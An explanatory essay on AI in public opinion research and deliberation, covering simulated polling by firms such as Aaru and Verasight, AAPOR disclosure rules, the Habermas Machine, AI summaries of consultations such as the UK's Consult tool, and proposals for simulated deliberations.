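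Readers have to reach the end of Heartland Forward's documents to find any mention of simulation. The press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), refers to "Americans" and "respondents" and mentions a "simulation-based polling methodology" only in its closing note. The same sentence describes Aaru as "surveying general-population adults", so a reader could still think that adults had answered. The summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), ends by explaining that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals". Neither document gives the exact number of simulated people, the dates, the AI model or any comparison with real people's answers.

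The summary gives percentages to one decimal place, with 52.6% trusting physicians and 52.1% trusting nurses. It also says that nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. A simulated respondent has never been pregnant and has no relatives, so this figure is a prediction of what people would report. The press release reported this as "Nearly 60% of Americans report direct or secondhand experience", which looks like evidence of how common complications are. Readers know that such numbers normally come from interviews, so they may assume these did too, much as they may assume that a careful-looking memo came from careful thought.

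On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated another simulated result, that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue. Axios attributed it to the nonprofit and did not mention Aaru or a simulation, so readers of this second story had no firm's name to look up.

The claim about doctors and nurses may well be true. *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that, in a February poll of nearly 1,700 American adults, the vast majority trusted public health information from their own primary care physicians. But the simulation added little reason to believe the claim. The February poll cannot be used to check Aaru's 52.6% either, because the questions differed.

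The maternal health campaign later commissioned a poll of real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that the poll surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points. An alert reader might have noticed that the March coverage lacked these details, though news stories about genuine polls sometimes do too.

### From a profile to a percentage

Heartland Forward's documents explain little about how Aaru produced its figures. The survey company Verasight has described its own silicon sampling in much more detail, including the full prompt. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, call their most elaborate version THESEUS. It had five steps:

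1. They drew 1,000 records from a large government survey, which gave each AI agent a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. They added facts about the local area, such as its median income and its 2020 presidential vote.
3. The government records contain no political views. Using about 15,000 of Verasight's interviews with people, the researchers trained statistical models to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.
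4. They gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked it to reason about how such a person would think. For each of 16 survey questions, it then gave a probability for every possible answer.
5. They weighted the agents to match the population and added up their answers.

If *w* is an agent's weight and *p* the probability that it gives a certain answer, the published share for that answer is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

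One agent represented a low-income Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with no party affiliation and very liberal views, who had not voted in 2024. If the model gives him a 30% chance of approving of the president and his weight is 1.2, he adds 0.36 to the top of the fraction and 1.2 to the bottom. Using probabilities avoids one fault of the Korean simulation, which counted only each agent's most likely answer.

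The researchers also set part of the result in advance. In an earlier test, the personas had almost never answered "don't know" to an unfamiliar question. The THESEUS prompt therefore specified an expected rate for that answer of 2% to 5% on presidential approval and 18% to 35% on little-discussed policies. A reader who saw only the final table might mistake the share of undecided people for a finding.

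*Synthetic respondents* distinguishes two uses of these methods. In group-level simulation, a researcher gives the model demographic profiles and tries to reproduce how opinion divides within a group. In individual prediction, the researcher builds a "digital twin" from a particular person's past answers or characteristics, then predicts how that person would answer new questions. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group total, but a twin's answers can be checked against the real person's. Despite the report's title, the THESEUS agents are closer to group-level simulation, because the researchers predicted the agents' politics and had no matching people to check them against.

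### Evidence from profiles and interviews

Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the backgrounds of real participants in American election surveys. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, recounts that when asked to describe Democrats or Republicans in four words, the model, like the human participants, sometimes wrote a mini-essay or nothing at all. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that it linked backgrounds to attitudes much as people with those backgrounds did. The result was striking for such an early model, but the profiles included party and ideology, which reveal a lot about how an American will vote.

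The best evidence that AI can predict how a particular person will answer a survey comes from a Stanford study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a model each person's full transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person. The participants also took the survey themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

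Press reports often describe these agents as 85% accurate. In fact they matched about 69% of their participants' answers. The participants matched about 81% of their own answers after two weeks, and the 85% compares the two:

$$\frac{\text{agent's match with the person}}{\text{person's match with themselves}} = \frac{69\%}{81\%} \approx 85\%$$

Dividing by self-consistency is reasonable because nobody can expect a model to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews helped considerably. The official might recover the cost of such interviews by asking the agents many more questions later, as long as the residents' opinions had not changed.

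### Verasight's four tests

Morris and colleagues ran four studies over about a year, the last of which was THESEUS. In the first, they gave GPT-4o-mini short descriptions of 1,500 real respondents and had it answer as each one. Its overall estimate of Donald Trump's approval was only about four points off. But errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points, and the model answered that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. On a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, it put the less popular side ahead.

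In the second study, the researchers switched to GPT-5 and added people's voting history and their opinion of Trump's tariffs. Some answers improved and others got worse. The third study compared GPT-5.2's answers with real people's answers to 52 questions on subjects from health care to technology, and the average error was 14.5 points per answer option. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* explains that the company had invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for this test, so it had not simply picked hard ones itself.

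THESEUS did better, with an average error of 6.6 points. On two questions it came close to the accuracy of a real poll of 1,000 people, missing by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections and by 2.1 on approval of Trump. But it missed by 9.2 points on deporting all undocumented immigrants, by 11.0 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. A question about a congestion charge that no pollster has ever put to the city's residents probably belongs with these harder ones.

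Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. A margin of error calculated from the number of agents would therefore show only how much the results would vary if the simulation were repeated. Giving the agents news summaries made the results worse in most cases, because the agents treated the summaries as instructions and their answers became too similar.

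Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. Pew Research Center, which also surveys people, reached a similar conclusion in September. Its synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Both organisations published their prompts, so others can check whether they tested the method fairly.

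Election results provide an independent benchmark for both synthetic data and polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The root mean square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polling averages. This is weaker evidence than the survey comparisons because the measure gives extra weight to large misses. A single race in which the simulation missed by 20 points and the polls were exactly right would account for the whole difference.

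### A small total error and large group errors

An accurate total can also hide serious errors about the groups within it. The THESEUS errors averaged 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. The simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and the simulated Republicans not right-leaning enough, so their errors partly cancelled in the total.

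Suppose the official commissions a simulation of support for the congestion charge, with these invented results:

| Group | Share of residents | Real support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive into the centre | 45% | 90% | 76% | −14 |
| Drive in every day | 45% | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Drive in occasionally | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All residents | 100% | 50% | 49.1% | −0.9 |

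The total error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share: 0.45 × (−14) + 0.45 × 12 + 0 = −0.9. If the official checked the total against a real poll, the simulation would look very accurate. But it puts the gap between daily drivers and people who never drive in at 54 points instead of 80, so she would go into the council meeting expecting a much milder argument.

Verasight's party errors may come more from how the simulated agents were built than from the language model. Morris and colleagues predicted each agent's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, all based on demographic and geographic facts. If they drew these traits independently, as their description suggests, a simulated Democrat and a simulated Republican with the same background were equally likely to be assigned a past vote for Trump. These profiles would pull the results for both parties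 towards the middle whichever language model was used. This would also explain why the results for Black voters, young people and graduates were not pulled in the same way, since the agents' race, age and education came from real records.

Pew found the opposite distortion in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. The direction of the error may depend on how the supplier built the respondents, so buyers of simulated data cannot apply one standard correction.

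Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models did much worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This is a particular problem because simulation might seem most useful for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. They also found that presenting the same facts about respondents in a different order could move the overall result by ten points or more. Two firms with identical data could therefore report different majorities without either making an obvious mistake.

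Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson proposed two reasons for such failures in a 2025 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence. Writers rarely state their own identity, so much of what a model learns about a group comes from text by outsiders. Training also favours the most likely continuation, which tends to remove variety within the group. In studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities, they found that models' answers could resemble outsiders' ideas of a group more than its members' own answers, and were less varied than those members' answers. The GPT-6 Sol personas in the Korean survey also lacked variety, often giving identical answers.

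Errors are even harder to remove when models all make them in the same direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (February 2026) asked models about public opinion every day and compared the answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 American election. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), every model overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris, often by a lot. Averaging several models would not have corrected this.

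### Cheap preview or poll

Firms that sell simulations have a reasonable complaint about ordinary polls. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to Morris and colleagues, and pollsters use statistical models to adjust for those who don't. Simulations are faster and cheaper. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* advertises results in under two hours with an average error of 3.3 points, measured against figures from organisations such as Pew and Gallup. That comparison is a fair test only if the system had no access to those figures beforehand. Heartland Forward's summary claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, but the evidence from Verasight and Pew makes that very hard to believe.

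Some of the people who build these tools make more modest claims. Key interviewed James He, co-founder of the simulation company Artificial Societies, who hopes policymakers will consult simulated societies but thinks they should also talk to the people affected. Jon Nash's company, Prime Radiant, is developing a tool that suggests topics for canvassers to raise on each street in a British mayoral election. Nash said there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, where results have to withstand criticism. Residents can quickly correct a poor suggestion when a canvasser raises it at the door, but nobody can correct a percentage in a council report that quickly.

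Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that the more established approach combines simulated and real respondents. In one version, researchers simulate the whole population, interview a random sample of real people, and use the simulation's errors on that sample to correct the total:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for everyone} + \text{average (real answer} - \text{prediction) in the sample}$$

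Suppose a simulation predicts 60% support for the charge across the city. Among 500 residents chosen at random, it predicts 57%, but 48% actually support it. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate is 51%. If the model predicts individuals well, this estimate will be more precise than one from the 500 interviews alone. If it predicts them badly, the official gains no precision, but the interviews still correct for the model's bias. Counting simulated people as extra respondents would not correct for it.

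FiftyPlusOne, an American site that averages polls, excludes results from fully or partly simulated samples because they include predictions of what people would say, not just answers people gave. It also has a statistical objection. Averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations often rely on similar data and may share mistakes. They may also use earlier polls as input, in which case an average that included them would count some evidence twice. FiftyPlusOne's founders include G. Elliott Morris, who co-wrote the Verasight report, so the site and the report are not independent critics. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, states a similar rule for Pew's own work: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

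The distinction between a forecast and a poll matters even when the forecast is accurate. If residents turn against the charge after a bus strike, a new poll can detect the change, but a simulation can show it only if its builders have included the strike and correctly predicted the reaction. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation company Semilattice, told Key he expects people to trust simulated opinion eventually, as they trust weather forecasts. Anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day, whereas checking a simulated opinion requires conducting the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

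Political parties also want to test messages on simulated focus groups. *Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper by Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, and his colleagues, examines when parties can use such groups. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that they asked whether simulation really works as a microscope on voters and improves research. The answer should depend partly on what a party does with the transcript. A campaign that uses it to find a confusing phrase in a leaflet can easily test the phrase on real voters. But if the campaign uses it to decide which voters care about child care, it will run into the same errors about groups that Verasight and Pew found.

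### Disclosure rules

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, changed its rules in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), respondents are human beings, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created through AI. AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026) had already contained this rule in March, the month of the Axios story. Researchers who publish simulated responses must now:

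- identify them as AI-generated and describe how they generated them;
- report the number of human responses;
- state which tasks AI performed and how people checked its output;
- acknowledge the limitations of any AI tools.

Under these rules, Heartland Forward's summary would have needed a different title and a statement that the number of human responses was zero. The code also says that researchers should make good-faith efforts to correct clients who misrepresent their data, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the misrepresentation appeared. That would apply to a press release that described AI personas as "Americans".

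Samples that mix human and simulated respondents remain a difficulty. According to the code, "poll" implies that the *primary* source of data is human, so a firm might still use the word for a sample that is three quarters human and one quarter simulated. The firm would have to make clear that not all participants were human, but a headline writer could easily leave that out. The Insights Association's *Code in Action* is less strict about wording. It tells market researchers not to present synthetic data as equivalent to people's answers "without appropriate validation", which leaves open how much validation is enough.

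AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but it cannot compel news organisations to print the details, and disclosure depends on honest pollsters. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to fabricating survey data that several major poll aggregators, including FiftyPlusOne, had accepted. Nobody has said that Wedgewood used AI to invent its numbers. FiftyPlusOne became suspicious after examining the firm's raw data, and by then AI chatbots and search tools had used the fake polls in answers about 15 election races. If a consultant offers the official a poll of 2,000 residents, she should ask how many respondents were real people and request their anonymised answers.

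## AI that writes for a human group: the Habermas Machine and consultation summaries

Suppose the transport official now consults real residents about the congestion charge, and 2,000 of them write in. She has no time to read all their answers, so she asks a model to summarize them. The summary will read as smoothly as her first memo. This time she needs to know whether it fairly represents the people who wrote in.

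Researchers have tested AI that writes on behalf of a group in two settings. In small groups, a model drafts a joint statement and the members can correct it. In large consultations, a model summarizes the responses for officials, and most respondents aren't involved after that.

### From five opinions to one statement

The best-known system for small groups is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK. A typical round had these steps:

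1. About five people each wrote a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements meant to express the group's common ground.
3. A smaller model read each person's opinion and predicted how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and kept the winner. Its counting method stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
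5. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The members ranked these themselves, and the top one went back to the group.
6. Each member wrote a private critique. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also ranked.
7. The members chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

A round took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another. The developers had trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings. Because this training aims at endorsement, endorsement is a natural measure of the system's success but weak evidence of anything else.

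### A narrow win over amateur mediators

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and could earn a bonus if the group preferred theirs. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

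Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's opening summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but these judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the group's opinions or included the minority view.

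The human mediators were not professionals, and neither side had a critique round in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and people took several minutes.

Participants' beliefs about the machine may also have affected their ratings. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. An experimenter could test whether beliefs affect ratings by showing people the same statement with different descriptions of who or what wrote it.

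The evidence for the critique round is stronger. In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued it more because they had put in extra work, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the critiques did improve the text in the judgment of the people who wrote them.

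### Small shifts in opinion

The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and a four-to-one split scores 60.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person switches from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

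Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement did not change. They exchanged only written paragraphs, although the paper's summary describes them as having "directly exchanged views". No group in the study held a conversation, so the study cannot show whether the machine works better than conversation. These participants also skipped the critique round, which may account for part of the difference. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in a similar way when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so a good compromise text may have this effect whoever writes it.

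The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. It met online for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions, without expert witnesses or a fact-finding stage. Agreement rose again, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

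A slant in the model could produce shifts like these. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved more towards a position when more of the groups' statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, but with only nine questions, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also measured only which side a statement favoured, not which arguments it included.

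### Minority views in the statement

About three quarters of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To see how much the minority influenced the text, the researchers used a program that places any text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight, *w*:

$$\text{statement} = w \times \text{minority opinion} + (1 - w) \times \text{majority opinion}$$

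Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. The critiques raised it to 0.36 in the revised statements. Members who thought the draft leaned too far towards the majority were evidently able to shift it towards the minority.

The members' own opinions moved the other way more often. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A fair position on the line also does not guarantee a fair account of the reasons. For example, a statement that supports a congestion charge "with suitable exemptions" could be in the right place without mentioning that care workers have no bus at five in the morning.

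### Common ground or acceptable wording

The data are all from 2023, and the system used Chinchilla, a 2022 model. A newer general model would not necessarily do better, because the specially trained Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro when the researchers gave Gemini only instructions. Critics of the paper have argued mainly about what its results mean.

Flechtner says that the results fit two explanations, not that they are wrong. Participants may have taken in one another's reasons and found common ground, or the machine may have produced wording that everyone could accept without anyone changing their mind. Either would lead to high approval ratings. Suppose two councillors endorse the sentence "The charge must be fair to people with no alternative." One means that night workers should be exempt, and the other means that there should be no charge until the city has built a tram. They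 will disagree again as soon as someone drafts the rules.

Figures in the original study suggest that wording explains part of the approval. Participants reported no change in their views after 60.3% of rounds, yet after 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Even if they preferred the group statement in all of the other 39.7% of rounds, that leaves about 27% of all rounds in which they preferred it despite reporting no change. This could be harmless, since a longer, polished text may well express someone's view better than a paragraph written in five minutes. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, because participants also reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of rounds.

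Flechtner also argues that the machine depends on predicting people's rankings, while language models rank policies less coherently than people do. This argument is less convincing, because the developers trained the ranking model on real people's rankings, and real participants then ranked the statements it selected.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects to the procedure because participants write and rate in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. An article in Communications of the ACM likewise calls it misguided to describe such isolated, machine-mediated interaction as deliberation. Palomo Hernández adds that the design makes agreement necessary, whereas Habermas asks only that people be open to reaching it. In the experiments, a model also generated the questions from the developers' examples, and the developers removed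 any questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

The developers defend the machine in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which describes its outputs as proposals that people can criticise, revise and reject. A statement could also say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, rather than announce a consensus. In surveys after the experiments, participants said they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure. The developers concede that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy.

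This is a good answer to the charge that the machine decides for people, provided the group can reject every statement. A ranking always produces a winner, even from a poor list, so the winning statement is evidence of agreement only if the members also endorse it. AI facilitation may also deter some people from taking part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

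Flechtner suggests testing for common ground with a measure like the DRI, which compares people's agreement on considerations with their agreement on policies. An experimenter could randomly assign groups to the Habermas Machine, to a conversation with a human facilitator, or to a polished statement that the machine had written for a different group. Everyone would privately rate the same considerations and rank the same concrete policies before and after. If the machine's groups improved no more on the test than those who read another group's statement, the process would have added little beyond attractive wording. It would also help to ask members what their statement implies for particular cases, such as a nurse who drives in for a night shift. If members who endorsed the same sentence gave opposite answers, the sentence would have hidden their disagreement.

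### Thousands of opinions in one summary

Members of a group of five can compare the statement with what they wrote, but in a large consultation few people could compare a summary with more than their own response. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well models summarise at that scale. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and online identity.

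Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how well it represented their opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

General-purpose AI models were poor substitutes for these human judges. When models rated the same summaries with the same instructions, the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between people. Only one person gave each rating, so the data cannot show how closely two people with similar opinions would have agreed. But the general models also missed something that a program could learn, because a small model trained on the human ratings reached an average correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general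 model.

The researchers used their trained judge to compare 18 models' summaries. Overall scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the number of opinions in a summary rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who said no. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. One unit on the judge's scale equals eight points on the raters' scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a rating point.

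People can be wrong about whether others share their view, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions that were unusual in content. The gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The people picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. For example, one person who felt in a minority had written only that more data on tariffs was needed, and another person, whose answer was unusual in content, used AI to help ferment kombucha.

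These gaps are based on scores from the trained judge, not from the people whose opinions were summarised. The judge's ranking of the five models also matched people's ranking least well on representation, with a correlation of 0.60. A judge trained on few unusual opinions might fail to detect them in a summary, which would exaggerate the gap. The finding is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if the minority respondents had rated the summaries themselves.

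A short summary must leave something out, and omitting the kombucha does little harm, but how rarely a point comes up is a poor guide to its importance. If 12 of the official's 2,000 respondents mention the missing early bus, they may have identified the main flaw in the scheme. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight after they had read the draft and objected to it. Respondents to a consultation would need a similar chance to read the draft summary and object to it.

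### Consult's first live use

The UK government has built its own tool for this work, called Consult. It first used the tool on a live consultation in Scotland about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), a press release from the UK's technology department, describes the procedure. Consult proposed a list of themes for each of six open questions, Scottish officials checked and refined the lists, and Consult then sorted the responses into the themes. Because this was the first live use, officials also reviewed every response by hand.

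Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, found the tool generally good at matching responses to themes. Its F1 score was 0.76 out of a possible 1. If the tool assigns *t* themes in total, the reviewers assign *h*, and *m* of these match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{t + h}$$

If the tool and the reviewers each made 100 assignments, 76 would match. The tool would have missed 24 of the reviewers' assignments and made 24 that they did not. People also disagree about such sorting, as DSIT points out, so 0.76 is not necessarily a poor result. The most useful comparison would be the score for agreement between two officials who sorted the same responses independently.

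DSIT calls the results "nearly identical" to the officials'. That description fits the ranking of themes by frequency better than the sorting of individual responses, because the differences hardly affected the ranking. A ranking is not very sensitive to errors about rare themes. If 900 people mention cost and 20 mention early shifts, the tool could miss half of the 20 without changing the order. The F1 score measures how well the tool sorts responses into an agreed list of themes, so it cannot show that the list lacks a theme.

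The check was also quick, with a median review time of about 23 seconds according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. The test would be stricter if reviewers sorted the responses before seeing the tool's choices, since people readily accept a suggestion already on the screen.

DSIT estimates that analysing about 500 consultations a year takes officials 75,000 days and costs £20 million. To reduce this, it planned to use Consult on major consultations without having officials manually review every response. Officials would still check the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard. One official said the tool "takes away the bias" of individual analysts. It may remove differences between analysts, but any bias of its own would affect every consultation in the same way.

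### What the public said about Consult

Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports what 144 UK adults thought of Consult in May and June 2025. Nesta, a research foundation working with the tool's developers, ran 18 small-group sessions in which people watched videos about Consult, discussed its risks and benefits, and voted. At the end, 60% felt positive about its use in public services and 18% felt negative. Only 42% said they were comfortable with the level of risk, while 34% said they were not.

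Participants liked the tool partly because people would check its output. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight, and they wanted more checking on sensitive or local issues. Many doubted that the tool would understand slang, sarcasm or strong emotion. More than three quarters were still worried that someone might manipulate it with misleading input.

The developers replied that human oversight would remain important and that they were testing the tool on dialect and sarcasm. They also reported that the AI costs for one recent consultation were less than £240, so the expensive part is the checking. That checking made participants comfortable with the tool, and their approval should not count as approval of a version with much less of it. Nesta recommends a new assessment if officials stop verifying the themes, but does not say the same about verifying individual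 responses.

Nesta used both people and AI to find the themes in these discussions, so its report on the public's views of AI analysis relies partly on AI analysis. Readers can at least compare the themes with the vote totals and quotations in the report.

### Checking a summary without the responses

A view missing from a summary is as hard to notice as a missing step in an explanation. It is even harder to notice when the summary is well written, because smooth transitions and a paragraph headed "Other concerns" make it look complete. A care worker who responded might notice that the summary doesn't mention the early bus, but she cannot tell whether 11 others raised it too. The official could find out only by going back to the responses, which the summary was meant to save her from reading.

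People also write summaries with similar faults. Sharoff's chapter describes all 5,734 participants in the Habermas Machine study as a representative sample of UK residents, but the researchers recruited only the 200 people in the virtual assembly to be representative. The sentence reads well, and readers could find the mistake only by checking the original paper. Readers of a consultation summary can't make a similar check if the council doesn't publish the responses.

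The official could read a random sample. If a share *s* of respondents raise a point, the chance that a sample of *n* responses contains none of them is about

$$(1 - s)^n$$

If 1% of people raise a point, a sample of 100 responses would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss it only 5% of the time. Reading 300 responses at 23 seconds each takes about two hours. But if only 12 of her 2,000 respondents raise the early bus, a sample of 300 would still miss it about 16% of the time. She might also do better to read the responses that don't fit any theme well, since a missing theme is most likely to appear there.

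The Habermas Machine's developers acknowledge in their essay that a statement based on 1,000 opinions is already hard to check and might include opinions that nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. Members could check their own table's statement before it was combined with others. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it could leave out a concern shared by a minority spread across the tables. If 100 people share a concern and one sits at each table, each table's statement may leave it out as one person's worry, although a count of all 1,000 people would have shown that a tenth of them share it.

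The official could borrow the critique round more directly by sending respondents the draft and asking what it leaves out, but she might then receive hundreds of critiques and need another summary. It would be simpler to show each person the themes the tool assigned to their answer and ask whether any are wrong or missing. Each respondent would check only their own answer, which they know best. The care workers could then report that the tool had filed their comment about the early bus under "general opposition to the charge".

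## Proposals to simulate deliberation or add AI participants

A consultation collects separate answers, but the transport official may want people to discuss the charge together. A real panel takes months to organise and needs a budget she may not have. Some scholars propose having a model write the discussion instead. Others would keep the human group and add an AI participant to represent people who are absent. Nearly all say that AI should not replace the public, though not all their proposals are consistent with this.

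### A simulated deliberation on school mental health

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose using models to run hypothetical deliberations "to support rather than replace human judgment".

Their worked example uses GPT-4o and the question of how American schools should respond to students' mental health problems. The prompts in their appendix take the model through five steps:

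1. It invents ten participants, names any important group it has left out and revises the list.
2. It receives background information from the user.
3. It writes discussions in which two groups list the values at stake.
4. It mixes the groups, has them propose policies, and mixes them again to discuss each policy's advantages and drawbacks.
5. It ranks the policies for each participant.

In the excerpt Rountree and Gastil print, a parent wants therapy for children whose families can't afford it, and a school counsellor complains that students in crisis wait weeks to see her. A teacher then asks who will see the records if schools start tracking mental health. A school board could use this exchange because it shows the conflict between privacy and access within a few lines. Rountree and Gastil admit that the dialogue is tidier than real conversation and compare the problem to a novelist's.

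The simulation is also like a novel in that one model writes all the parts, including both the teacher's objection and the head teacher's answer. The last prompt includes an instruction to make sure that the rankings match each participant's values. The DRI measures this match between reasons and preferences. In a real group, deliberation has to produce the match, but in the simulation a good match shows mainly that the model followed its instructions.

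Rountree and Gastil leave open whether models can simulate good judgement. They suggest comparing simulations with human groups, and ask how people should use simulations if their quality proves high enough. Jang and colleagues compared six simulated panels with the Korean reactor poll, and all six reached the opposite conclusion from the real panel. That weakens the case for using simulations as advice, but some uses don't depend on predicting what the public would conclude.

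### Practice for facilitators

One such use is training facilitators who guide small-group discussions. A trainee would follow a simulated discussion and could interrupt at any moment, and the model would continue the discussion in response. Afterwards, the simulated participants would fill in a survey about how fairly the trainee had treated them. The trainee could then try a different approach with the same group, and an experienced facilitator could compare the two versions and point out what real people might have done.

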